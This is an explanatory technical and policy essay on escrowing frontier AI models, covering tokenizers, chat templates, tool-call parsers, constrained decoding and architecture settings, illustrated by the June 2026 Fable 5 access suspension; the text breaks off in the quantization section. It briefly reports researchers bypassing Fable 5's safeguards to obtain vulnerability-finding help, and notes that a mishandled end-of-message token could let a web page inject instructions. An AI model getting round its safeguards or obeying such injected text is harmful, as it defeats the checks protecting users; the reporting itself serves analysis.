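# What a Frontier AI Model Held in Escrow Needs Besides Its Weights

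## What an escrowed model is for and why weights alone do nothing

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Few organisations can build one. The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such models, and all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from those two countries, according to figures in Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Nearly everyone else rents access. A ministry or a bank sends text to the developer's servers, or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and gets text back without ever holding a copy of the model.

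Escrow is one way round this. In an escrow arrangement a neutral party holds something valuable and hands it over only when agreed conditions come true. Companies that depend on a small software supplier have long used it: the supplier lodges its source code with an agent, and the customer gets the code if the supplier goes out of business. (Such deposits often turn out to be incomplete when somebody tries to use them, a record that the section on testing takes up.)

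An escrow arrangement for a frontier model would have three parties. The depositor is the developer, the escrow agent holds the deposit but may not use it, and the beneficiary is the state or organisation that may run the model after the deposit is released. The escrow deposit is everything the developer hands over. Its core is the weights, the numbers that training produced, which are stored on disk as large arrays called tensors. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

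### What a state would be insuring against

*Import Imperatives*, Leicht's April 2026 essay on how middle powers should buy AI, sorts the buyer's risks into three levels. Suppliers can raise their prices, ration computing power when it runs short, or cut the buyer off. Escrow is a remedy for a cutoff but does little about the other two risks.

Leicht argues that a buyer cannot entirely escape the risk of being cut off, since a country that ran its whole economy on its own models and computing power would go broke before the emergency came. The essay's partial remedies are secure domestic data centres for national-security work, with developers' contracts to match, and a second-rank developer in a friendly country to fall back on. An escrow deposit would fit beside the first of these. In discussing rationing, Leicht also notes that serving a model takes a great deal of computing power and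 that nobody can stockpile AI capability. That is true of the chips, but the model's files can be stored, so a deposit stockpiles the files and leaves the beneficiary to find the computing power. The stored model would also fall behind as developers release better ones, so Woodward and Rogoyski's description of any capability that trails the frontier, "a floor, not parity", would apply to it too.

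A state whose developers produce frontier models might accept escrow to keep other states from building their own, as happened with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars between them on their own systems (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou). Woodward and Rogoyski draw the parallel with AI, arguing that when one state controls a capability everybody needs, even friendly states duplicate it because they never fully believe the assurances. An escrowed copy is a stronger assurance than a promise. The risk that the supplier fails is a second reason to want a deposit. Woodward and Rogoyski think the leading laboratories are commercially fragile, though they expect another firm to buy a failing one before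 its service stops.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The cut-off risk was mostly speculative until Friday 12 June 2026. Three days earlier Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted organisations working on defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the company received a US government directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that it was disabling both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*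 (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall, and found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned nineteen days after the directive, which *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds down to two weeks.

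*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, points out that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO lost access to Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model ten days after gaining it. The paper names the model as Mythos 5 and dates the access to 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Mythos 5, so the first access was presumably to an earlier version. The French AI and Digital Council's note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called the episode the arrival of a "kill switch" that people had until then only talked about, and warned that hosting data and computing power on French soil would not have stopped it. Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost them when everyone else did, because the legal duty fell on the models' supplier, wherever the servers were.

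A deposit might not have helped much over nineteen days, because a beneficiary with no data centre ready could easily have spent that long getting the model to start. The letter also required a licence before either model was exported, re-exported or transferred within a country to any foreign person, and releasing a deposit to a foreign government looks very much like one of those three things. Whoever drafts an escrow agreement would therefore need the producer state's consent to release in advance, or the copy will be stuck when it is needed. Escrow is worth its cost in a longer ban, if that consent has already been given. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that June 2026 may prove an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse an instrument once they have seen it work.

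They advise dependent states to keep a fallback as weights in local storage and to test it regularly, but they warn that possession of weights is "necessary but not sufficient". They were writing about open-weight models, which anyone may download, and they meant that hardware is also needed, since Moonshot recommends sixty-four or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) to serve Kimi K3. More is missing for a closed model, because nobody outside the developer has the other necessary files or software that supports it. An open-weight model usually comes with those files and already has public software that supports it.

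### One request, from question to answer

The easiest way to see what a model needs besides its weights is to follow a single request through it. Suppose an engineer at a national grid operator types, "Which substations reported a fault last night?"

The engineer's question reaches the weights as part of a list of integers. The service's operator has written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that goes before every user's text. The chat template combines the system prompt, a description of the available tools and the question into one string, with special markers that show who is speaking and where the model's turn begins. The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The same integers would stand for different words in a different vocabulary.

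Each integer picks out one row of a table in the weights, and the computation for that token starts from that row. The architecture code, meaning the program and its settings, then determines which arrays multiply which numbers, in what order, and what happens between multiplications. The weights don't include these instructions, because a tensor on disk has only a name, a shape and its contents. Low-level routines called inference kernels carry out each operation on a particular kind of chip, and a serving engine spreads the weights over many chips, queues the requests and calls the kernels. If the developer has quantized the weights, storing them with fewer bits to save memory, the kernels also need the recipe for turning those bits back into usable numbers.

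The result of all this arithmetic is one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the service still has to choose. It usually turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator picks. If two tokens score 2 and 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1, and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. So the same weights give noticeably more varied answers to the same question at T = 1 than at T = 0.5. The engine adds the chosen token to the list and repeats the calculation for the next one until the model produces a token that marks the end of its turn.

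The model's first output may be a tool call instead of an answer, because the fault log is not in the weights. A tool call is text in a set format that names a tool and what to look up, and a model with the right training will produce one here. An output parser has to recognise the call and extract its parts. The scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns, then runs the search and appends the result to the conversation. Every step from the template onwards is repeated, and this time the model writes its answer, which the tokenizer turns from tokens back into text.

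Many services also run safety classifiers, which are separate models or small detectors that check requests and answers and may block some of them before the engineer sees a response. These classifiers might mistakenly block a question about faults in an electricity grid. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the service sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a faithful copy of that service would need that model's weights too.

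A beneficiary who receives only the weights file cannot run the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) makes the same division in the terms it uses for evaluators. It defines a model as the architecture together with the weights, and a system as the model plus its interface, data pipelines, safety filters and the setting in which people use it.

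### What existing proposals ask for

Much writing on AI governance treats the weights as the whole asset. *Certified Safe* (2024), a scheme for government approval of frontier models, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". Its concern was theft by a foreign state, and there the assumption is a sensible worst case because a state with good engineers can reconstruct much of what is missing, by trial and error if need be. But escrow has to plan for a beneficiary who has only the weights in a national emergency, and lacks the training company's tokenizer, code and the people who wrote it. On the commercial side, CFG, a European think tank, similarly argues that the leading providers' advantage lies increasingly in the stack around the weights, such as deployment infrastructure and safety tooling.

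Proposals for holding or sharing models under joint control have not specified what a model needs besides its weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body decides who gets a decryption key. That body would act much like an escrow agent, but the scheme covers only the weights, so a key would provide nothing else needed to run the model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses escrow by name, but the United States would deposit chips and other resources, as a pledge to hold back. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) comes closest to a sharing plan. Allied states would train a model together, and members would either access it through an interface or have it transferred to a licensed body on their own territory. Belfield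 does not specify what would have to be transferred with it.

No public proposal for escrowed or shared frontier weights seems to list what must accompany them, though a private contract or government paper may contain such a list.

### Three grades of reproduction

How much must accompany the weights depends on what the beneficiary wants to do, so it helps to decide that before discussing individual files. Three grades cover the useful range.

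- **Grade 1, it runs.** The model loads and produces sensible text, which would let the beneficiary confirm that the deposit is genuine, do rough work with it and start on repairs.
- **Grade 2, it behaves as the same model.** Given the same input and settings, it answers as the original did, within the variation that random choice brings, so the beneficiary could go on relying on the tests and prompts it had already developed for the original.
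- **Grade 3, it performs as the deployed service.** Tools, length of input, speed and filtering all match, and the beneficiary could move its daily operations across without rebuilding them.

A deposit can fall short of grade 2 without anyone noticing. Missing architecture code is obvious in the first hour, because the model will not start. But if the chat template is slightly wrong, the model still writes fluent text while doing somewhat worse at everything, and a beneficiary who never compared it with the original might attribute the result to the model itself.

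Grade 3 also requires choosing which service to copy. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. A government that wanted the deposit for cyber defence would find even a perfect grade 3 copy of Fable 5 frustrating, because Anthropic set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. That government would want Mythos 5, but Anthropic would have much stronger reasons to hesitate over depositing it.

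### Fixing the reference system first

Grades 2 and 3 are comparisons with a reference system, which is the live deployment the deposit is meant to reproduce, as it stood on a stated date. The date matters because a service can change while keeping its name. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time and also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anyone who checked a 10 June deposit against the live service in July would have found differences that had nothing to do with the deposit.

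The best description of what such a record should contain comes from a study of models whose weights are already public. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, looked at what happens when many companies host the same open-weight model, using request logs, price lists and speed measurements from the last quarter of 2025. Their unit is the "service object", which they write as a list of eight terms:

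S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

In order, these are the model variant, the provider, the protocol (the format programs use to communicate with the service), the context length (how much text one request can hold), the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement.

Most hosts charged close to the official price, but they differed considerably in other ways. Requests for DeepSeek-V3.2 routed to well-performing hosts had an average speed about 90 per cent higher than requests to the official host. Among 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 supported a given model through an OpenAI-compatible interface and only 3.6 through an Anthropic-compatible one, so a program written for the Anthropic format would fail at most of them. Some hosts reported success but returned an empty reply. Context length also mattered, since an endpoint that cannot hold a long document is useless for that document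 at any speed.

This evidence has limits. Several of the researchers work for the company whose routing service supplied the data, a conflict of interest they declare, and they did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good or whether every host ran exactly the published weights. For escrow, the definition matters more than the percentages, but it needs adapting. The provider is meant to change, because the beneficiary takes over, the price no longer matters, and time becomes the freeze date. The other five terms can be used unchanged in the description of the reference system.

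Even so, eight terms are too few. Li and colleagues warn that a host may quantize a model, fine-tune it, add safety layers, transform prompts, change the default settings for choosing tokens, or quietly send requests to a related variant, all without changing the model's name. They treat these changes as threats to their study's validity. In escrow, the developer knows about such changes but the beneficiary cannot see them from outside, so the developer, as depositor, has to write them down.

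The reference system also has to be described early. The description should include a set of fixed inputs and the outputs the live service returned for them, which can only be recorded while the service is running. Customers had no warning on 12 June, so anyone who had not already recorded how Fable 5 behaved during its three days on the market could not have started that evening.

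## Tokenizer, chat template and output parser

Two small components, the tokenizer and the chat template, prepare the grid operator's question for the model, and a third, the output parser, processes the model's output. The file list in Liu's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* shows 62 weight files and a 52-line chat template for a public copy of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. A developer packing a deposit in a hurry could omit one of these components or include a version that differs slightly from the one on its own servers.

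### From text to token numbers

Many large models split text into tokens by byte-pair encoding, which needs a pre-splitting rule, an ordered merge list and a vocabulary. The pre-splitting rule, or pre-tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces, mostly words with the space or punctuation mark in front of them. Inside each piece, the tokenizer starts from single bytes, which in English text are single letters. It finds the neighbouring pair that is highest on the merge list, joins it, and repeats until no pair in the piece is on the list. Then it looks up the number of each remaining fragment in the vocabulary. Merges never cross the boundary between two pieces, so the pre-splitting rule affects every later step.

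Take the word The in single quotation marks, with the real token numbers from Mistral Small 3.1, a model from the French company Mistral AI. Its vocabulary has 131,072 entries, and four matter here: the quotation mark is 1039, T is 1084, he is 1268 and The is 1784. Suppose the merge list gets to The in two steps:

1. h + e → he
2. T + he → The

Mistral's rule splits the text into two pieces, the opening quotation mark with its word and the closing quotation mark alone. The first piece starts as four characters. The two merges combine the last three into `The`, and no merge on the list joins the quotation mark to it. The weights receive the token IDs 1039, 1784, 1039.

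Changing only the pre-splitting rule can prevent the second merge. The widely used cl100k rule, found in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, first looks for English contractions such as 't and 'd, ignoring case. It matches the opening quotation mark and the T as if they ended a word like "don't", and cuts after them. T and he are then in different pieces, so they can't merge.

| Splitting rule | Pieces | Token numbers |
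|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own | 'The and ' | 1039, 1784, 1039 |
| cl100k type | 'T and he and ' | 1039, 1084, 1268, 1039 |

Both rows use the same vocabulary, merge list and weights, but in the second the model gets two fragments where it would have received one word in training.

Mistral made this mistake with Mistral Small 3.1. The tokenizer file it published on Hugging Face, where most developers release open models, contained the wrong rule, while the company's own software had the right one. In Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch*, an employee wrote that the two versions differed on under one per cent of tokens, and warned that anyone who had fine-tuned the model from the public file had used a broken tokenizer and might see worse results.

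Some kinds of text fare much worse than average. In *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, the user sanderland compared two tokenizer programs for another Mistral model on the string ".wizards.NOT.RELEASE.APPLICATION". One produced four tokens and the other eleven, because the second used an outdated rule that split full stops from words. It could therefore never use the vocabulary's single entry for ".RELEASE". Strings like this are common in software, though rare in prose.

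The deposit therefore needs the rule exactly as training used it, mistakes included. *Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026) rewrites the cl100k rule to run faster but keeps "bug-for-bug compatibility" with the original. The original wrongly splits `'Does` after the D, and *Peek2* leaves this alone because a fix might require retraining the tokenizer or even the model. An escrow agent's engineer who corrected the flaw would make the deposit worse.

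The damage a wrong rule does is hard to predict. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files of models that can write code, from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. In 26 of them, the field that names the pre-tokenizer was empty. The underlying engine, llama.cpp, then falls back on a generic rule and logs a warning that "generation quality will be degraded". Fourteen of the 26 worked anyway. The other twelve, all versions of one small coding model, solved between one and six of fifteen easy tasks. The generic rule changed 6 to 8 per cent of their prompt tokens, mostly in indentation and spacing, and 59 per cent of their answers were code that would not parse, about half of it because of indentation. Patodiya did not blame the missing field for the failures, because the other fourteen files worked without it.

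### The chat template

A chat model is trained on conversations in one exact layout, and the template has to reproduce that layout for every request. The template is usually a short program in Jinja, a language for filling text into forms. The template versions for successive models in Mistral AI's *Tokenization* differ by single spaces around the markers, and each space can change the token numbers.

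Patodiya's study includes a test of two files of a mid-sized coding model, which a volunteer had converted and uploaded without a chat template. The engine therefore used a generic layout, and in 28 of 30 trial answers the model continued past its answer and invented further turns of the conversation. Adding the right template, with the weights unchanged, raised the number of tasks solved out of 164 from 16 to 98 for one file and from 18 to 101 for the other.

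Templates have also become harder to copy. Kimi K3 has no Jinja template, and its layout exists only as a Python program that Moonshot publishes with the weights. Unsloth, which republishes models in converted form, put out a Jinja version within hours of the release. A contributor to Unsloth's page compared the prompts the two versions produced. They matched in 419 of the 824 test conversations without tools and in none of the 1,176 that declared tools. Most of the differences were in spacing and the order of fields, but one could mislead the model. If the model calls a weather tool and a clock together and the clock finishes first, Unsloth's template puts the clock's answer, 14:00, under the weather tool's name. Tools that run at the same time often finish out of order. The contributor compared only the text of the prompts, so how much worse K3's answers would have been is unknown.

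### Kimi K2 on vLLM

The output parser does the reverse, extracting tool calls from the text the model generates. A second parser often separates the model's reasoning from its answer. Both are separate from the weights. The launch command in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), for example, specifies a tool-call parser and a reasoning parser alongside the model. vLLM is an open-source serving engine, and its developers had to write their own K3 parser.

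The best-documented failure of these components occurred in an installation of Kimi K2 that used Moonshot's genuine published weights and a recent version of vLLM. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes testing it with Moonshot's public benchmark for hosts of the model, which sends 4,000 requests, many of which call for a tool. The installation produced 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's official service produced 1,286 and its faster version 1,301, with no malformed calls from either service.

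The largest fault was that vLLM silently dropped a setting that tells Kimi's template to end the prompt with the markers that open the assistant's turn. The function that applied the template accepted this setting through a catch-all for extra arguments, but vLLM, as a security measure, passes on only the arguments that a function lists by name. Without the markers, the prompt ended at the user's last word, and the model continued with plain text instead of replying. The tester found the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished string straight to the model, which fixed most of the failures.

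A second fault appeared in conversations that already contained tool calls. A message that only calls a tool has an empty text field. vLLM converted this field into a list with one empty item, because it keeps all messages in one standard form. Kimi's template could handle only a string there, so it printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt.

The third fault was in the parser. Every tool call in Kimi K2's format has an identifier such as functions.search:2, and vLLM's parser found the tool's name by splitting the identifier at the full stop. Sometimes the model wrote search:2 instead, and the parser crashed and discarded an otherwise correct call. The model had usually picked up the short form from earlier calls in the conversation, to which other software had given identifiers in a different format.

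After Moonshot's engineers corrected the published template and settings, the tester ran the benchmark again. The account gives two figures for the number of valid calls, 971 in the text and 1,007 in the table. The table's figure is the better one to use because 1,007 valid calls and 318 invalid ones add up to the table's total of 1,325. The 1,007 valid calls are about 4.6 times the first result and 78 per cent of the official service's result. The model also failed to call a tool in about 15 per cent of the cases where it should have, though random sampling probably explains part of that.

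Two remaining differences had nothing to do with the published files, because the missing parts existed only on Moonshot's servers.

The first was the renaming of past tool calls. *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the notes to Moonshot AI's test suite for other hosts, confirms that the official service rewrites every earlier identifier into the standard form before the model sees the conversation. K2 therefore never received a nonstandard identifier in Moonshot's own service, where the strict parser would have worked well enough. The second was the "Enforcer", a Moonshot component that restricts the model to the tools declared in the current request. Without it, K2 on vLLM sometimes called a tool from earlier in the conversation, such as an image generator, that the request no longer offered. The tester found that this caused the 318 invalid calls.

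A deposit made by copying K2's public files would have contained neither part. Even repairing the faults in the public files took a benchmark, engineers' help and new files from the developer, and a beneficiary in a cutoff would probably have none of these. Outsiders have since filled some of the gap for open models. A contributor, ZhanqiuHu, proposed code to limit calls in K2's format to declared tools. A reviewer replied that vLLM had long planned the feature but that tool formats vary too much between models for quick progress. vLLM now has such a feature, but according to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the caller must mark at least one tool as strict when the model may choose whether to call a tool. Nobody outside the developer can do this work in advance for a closed model.

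### Restricting the model to valid tool calls

The Enforcer uses constrained decoding, which *XGrammar-2* (2026) defines as masking invalid tokens at each step of generation. Before sampling each token, the engine checks which tokens a set of rules (a grammar) allows at that point and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity. Because exp(−∞) is zero in the sampling formula, the engine can never pick those tokens.

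Suppose the grid operator's request declares a fault-log search and a weather lookup, and an image generator appears only in the conversation's history. When the model begins a tool call, it scores the three names 2 for the fault-log search, 1 for the weather lookup and 3 for the image generator. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 24, 9 and 67 per cent, so the model would most likely call a tool the request doesn't declare. Masking the image generator raises the probability of the fault-log search to 73 per cent and that of the weather lookup to 27.

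A mask guarantees that the call is valid but cannot make it the right one. In the example the engine has a one-in-four chance of looking up the weather. Moonshot's service had no invalid calls on the benchmark, but the published numbers don't show how many of the 318 the Enforcer would have turned into useful calls and how many into valid calls to the wrong tool.

The software for masking is public, and MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) lists vLLM and several other engines among those that use its library. But the rules have to fit the model. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that when an engine enforces JSON, a common format for structured data, on a model that writes tool calls between its own tags, the mask blocks the tags and the model cannot call a tool. In *tool_choice*, a user of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, reported that the grammar had no entry for one of the model's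 special tokens, and the server either returned an error or looped until the request timed out. According to comments in vLLM's code, its parser for Kimi K3 deliberately skips the general JSON constraint and uses one built around K3's own markers. A deposit should therefore include the developer's actual grammars, or the program that generates them.

### The files to deposit

For the path from text to token numbers and back, the deposit should hold:

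- the vocabulary and the merge list, in the order that training used;
- the pre-splitting rule, with its known bugs and a note asking nobody to fix them;
- the special tokens, meaning the markers that structure a conversation, with their numbers and the rule for what happens when a user types one as ordinary text;
- the chat template, or the program that replaces it, with the default value of every setting;
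- whatever the live service does to a conversation before the template sees it, such as renaming identifiers or putting tool results back in order;
- the tool-call and reasoning parsers, and the grammars for constrained decoding;
- the preprocessing code for images and audio.

The last item matters because pictures and sound also reach the weights as numbers. Software resizes an image, scales its pixel values and cuts it into small squares. If it uses the wrong size or scale, the model receives a different picture. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls publishing a model "only half the battle", and the company's vendor tests also check image preprocessing.

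Special tokens are easy to get wrong, even for a developer working on its own files. After Kimi K3's release, a contributor to Moonshot AI's public page for the model found that its tokenizer still carried seven markers from Kimi K2. K3's vocabulary has 163,840 entries, numbered from 0 to 163,839, but the leftover markers were numbered 163,840 to 163,846, and the weights have no rows for those numbers. One way of calling the tokenizer treated a typed K2 marker as ordinary text, while another turned it into one of the out-of-range numbers. When the contributor looked up such a number in a stand-in table of the right size, the lookup crashed. K3's normal chat route avoids the problem, so it would have affected only software that tokenized users' text directly. A beneficiary rebuilding the service might well write such software.

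### Comparing token numbers

One test that needs no AI chips would catch most of the input-side faults. The developer takes a fixed set of conversations and records the exact list of token numbers that enters the model for each. The beneficiary runs the same conversations through the rebuilt software and compares the lists. They should be identical, so the comparison needs no statistics, unlike a benchmark score. The tester in the Kimi K2 case found the faults there without looking at token numbers, but recommended checking the numbers for the subtlest problems and called them "the ultimate ground truth".

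Choosing the conversations is the hard part. In 2024, llama.cpp's conversion script, *convert-hf-to-gguf-update.py*, used a simple form of the test. It encoded one string containing emoji, runs of digits, Chinese, Khmer, Bulgarian and oddly capitalised contractions, then computed a fingerprint of the resulting numbers. It would not convert a model whose fingerprint was not already listed. A single string can miss differences between tokenizers. When developers added Carbon, a model that reads DNA sequences, its tokenizer had the same fingerprint as an ordinary Qwen3 model's because the string contained no DNA, as they noted in llama.cpp's *vocab : add Carbon-3B (HybridDNATokenizer) support*.

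Adding more plain strings does not solve this. A volunteer compared a converted K3 tokenizer, which someone had offered to Moonshot AI, with the original on 1,016 strings of English, Chinese, code and random characters, and found no mismatches. But the converted version could not format a conversation. It also turned the text of K3's end-of-message marker, when typed by a user, into the real control token, while the original could keep it as harmless text. A user or a web page could have used that to end a message early and write instructions in what looked like a new one.

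The set therefore has to consist of whole conversations, and should include the cases that have already caused trouble:

- tool results that arrive out of order;
- empty fields;
- identifiers from other software;
- typed control markers;
- indented code;
- images, if the model takes them.

The test set should also be large. The person who compared Unsloth's template with the original wrote a replacement whose output matched the original's byte for byte on 24,000 random conversations. Another of Moonshot AI's discussion pages describes this work and a later test in a different build of llama.cpp. There the replacement failed whenever a tool result followed a tool call, because a variable's name clashed with a built-in function. The beneficiary therefore has to repeat the comparison in the engine it will use.

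The developer also has to record the numbers where they enter the model on the live service. If it instead runs the public template on a laptop, the list will leave out any hidden step, such as K2's renaming, and the rebuilt system will match a reference that the live service never used.

Comparing inputs does not test the parser or the grammars. To test the parser, the deposit needs stored samples of the model's raw output, each with the tool calls that the official parser extracted from it. Some samples should be malformed, because vLLM's *Kimi K3* warns that K3 occasionally writes a call in a format its own parser cannot read, and advises checking every call and retrying. To test the grammars, the developer can supply requests whose history mentions a tool that the request does not declare. If the beneficiary runs several hundred of these and the model calls an undeclared tool even once,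 the mask is absent or wrong.

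## Architecture code and number formats

After the tokenizer produces the right token numbers, the model has to do the right arithmetic on them. That depends on the architecture code and its settings, and on the number format, which determines the value of each stored weight. An error in any of these can produce wrong answers even when the deposit holds every tensor undamaged.

### Settings that no tensor records

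Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. One matrix of weights turns each token into a list of numbers called a query, and another turns it into a list called a key. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token and draws most on the tokens whose keys match best. Most models cut both lists into equal slices, called heads, and compare each slice separately, so different heads can capture different connections in the text.

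Suppose the grid operator's deposit contains a query matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Each query is 4,096 numbers long and can be split into 32 heads of width 128 or 64 heads of width 64. The file loads and the model produces text with either split, but the developer trained the model with only one of them.

A toy query of four numbers shows what the wrong choice does. A head scores each earlier token by the formula

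score = (query · key) / √d

where d is the head's width and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The exponential formula used for sampling, at a temperature of 1, then turns the scores into shares of attention. Let the query be (2, 0, 0, 2), and let two earlier tokens, A and B, have the keys (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). With one head of width 4, both tokens score 4/√4 = 2, so each gets half the attention. With two heads of width 2, the first head compares only the first two numbers. It scores A at 4/√2 = 2.83 and B at zero, and gives A 94 per cent of its attention. The second head gives B 94 per cent. A model trained to look at A and B separately would, under the wrong setting, see a blur of the two.

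How a model handles word order depends on another such setting. Many models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key. In a head of width d, pair i rotates by base^(−2i/d) radians per token. Llama 2 uses a base of 10,000 and Llama 3 a base of 500,000. For the middle pair of a head of width 128, the rotations of two tokens 100 places apart differ by 57 degrees with Llama 2's base and by 8 degrees with Llama 3's. The base is a single number in the settings and does not affect the shapes of the weight matrices.

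Kimi K3 has many of these settings, several of them unusual. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights belong to small sub-networks called experts, and a component called the router picks a few experts for each token. The table combines Moonshot AI's model card; LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), which describes how developers adapted the SGLang serving engine to the model; and *Kimi K3 GGUF*, the notes that the volunteer hudabey attached to a converted copy.

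| Setting | Value in Kimi K3 | What an engineer could read off the tensors |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in most attention layers | 96, each 128 wide | Only the product, 12,288 |
| Position encoding | None | Nothing |
| Experts used per token | 16 of 896 | The 896 |
| Activation function, which bends each expert's intermediate values | SiTU, with constants 4 and 25 | Nothing |
| Layers per block, for mixing in results from earlier layers | 12 | At most a hint |

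An engineer could not safely guess K3's settings from common practice or an earlier model. Many programs compute the head width by dividing the model's width by the number of heads, but for K3 that is 7,168 divided by 96, which is not a whole number. Copying the expert count from Kimi K2.5, which used 8 of 384, would activate half as many experts as K3 needs.

Open models usually carry these values in a short file named config.json. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that the loading software needs this file to build the model before it can load any weights, and that a missing or inconsistent file often makes the model unusable. Other errors are harder for the beneficiary to notice because the model still runs. K3's settings use token 163,586 as the signal to stop generating, but its tokenizer lists token 163,585 as the end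 of a text. According to hudabey, conversions that copy the tokenizer's number never stop generating in a chat.

The operations themselves can also be slightly wrong. In most K3 layers, attention keeps a fixed-size state, a running summary that the model overwrites at every token. SGLang speeds up generation by guessing several tokens ahead, so it has to restore the earlier state when a guess fails. Its developers did this by storing each step's inputs and replaying the accepted ones. An early version recalculated one factor, the gate, with a slightly different formula. LMSYS reports that every output looked correct while the state drifted from its correct value. The developers fixed this by reusing the gate values from the first calculation, and the restored state now matches the state from normal generation bit for bit. They could recognise the drift because they had a correct version to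 compare with.

### Could engineers rebuild the code from the weights?

A beneficiary could try to work out the settings by trial and error, because a model with a wrong setting predicts ordinary text badly. Four plausible head counts, five position bases and six expert counts make 120 combinations. A program could test them all unattended and keep the one that predicts best.

If the design is published, engineers may not need the search. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and that it was a quantized copy of an old model Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*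 reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early tests. Users had it running within days without Mistral's help, because it used Llama 2's design, which public software already supported. They could also reuse other parts of Llama 2. The sample code in *miqu 1 70b sf GPTQ*, for example, loads its public tokenizer.

There were still mistakes. A volunteer, 152334H, converted the leaked weights for use in other software and described the tensor shapes in *miqu-1-70b-sf* as "rotated less wrongly" than in someone else's earlier attempt. A square matrix is easy to transpose by accident because it has the same shape when its rows and columns are swapped, so a program will load it without an error.

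A model with a new design is much harder to run. In July 2026 hudabey converted all of K3's weights to the llama.cpp file format by rearranging bytes without changing any value, and published a script to check this. Standard llama.cpp still could not run the files because it had no code for K3's architecture. SGLang and vLLM could run K3 on the day of its release only because their developers had started earlier. LMSYS credits collaboration with Moonshot and NVIDIA, and vLLM had previewed its K3 work a week before the weights became public.

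Even professionals who move a published model from one program to another start from working code. The guide in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* has the engineer install the original repository and run the original model before porting it. A beneficiary without the developer's code cannot take that step. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a method for recovering a model's structure, also needs a working program, though it can be compiled rather than readable source code. The method decompiles the program and infers each operation from the recovered code.

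Coding agents make the search easier than it was in 2024. Moonshot AI reports that late in K3's development an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising low-level routines. An agent could try the 120 combinations, and it might guess an unfamiliar operation from tensor names and shapes. But the model usually predicts well only when several settings are right together, so a half-correct guess is hard to recognise. A search also covers only the options that somebody thought to include. If nobody included SiTU, the search would settle on the nearest familiar function, and the result might be a working but weaker model.

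The objection holds for models like Llama 2, where the missing code would delay a competent team by days. Nobody can reliably estimate the delay for a closed frontier model, because there seems to be no public case of anyone reconstructing a large model with an undisclosed design from its weights alone. Leaving out the code and settings would save almost no space.

### What a stored weight is worth

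Developers usually train in 16-bit numbers or larger ones and then quantize the weights for use. The simplest recipe stores a small integer for each weight and one scale for a group of them:

value ≈ scale × integer

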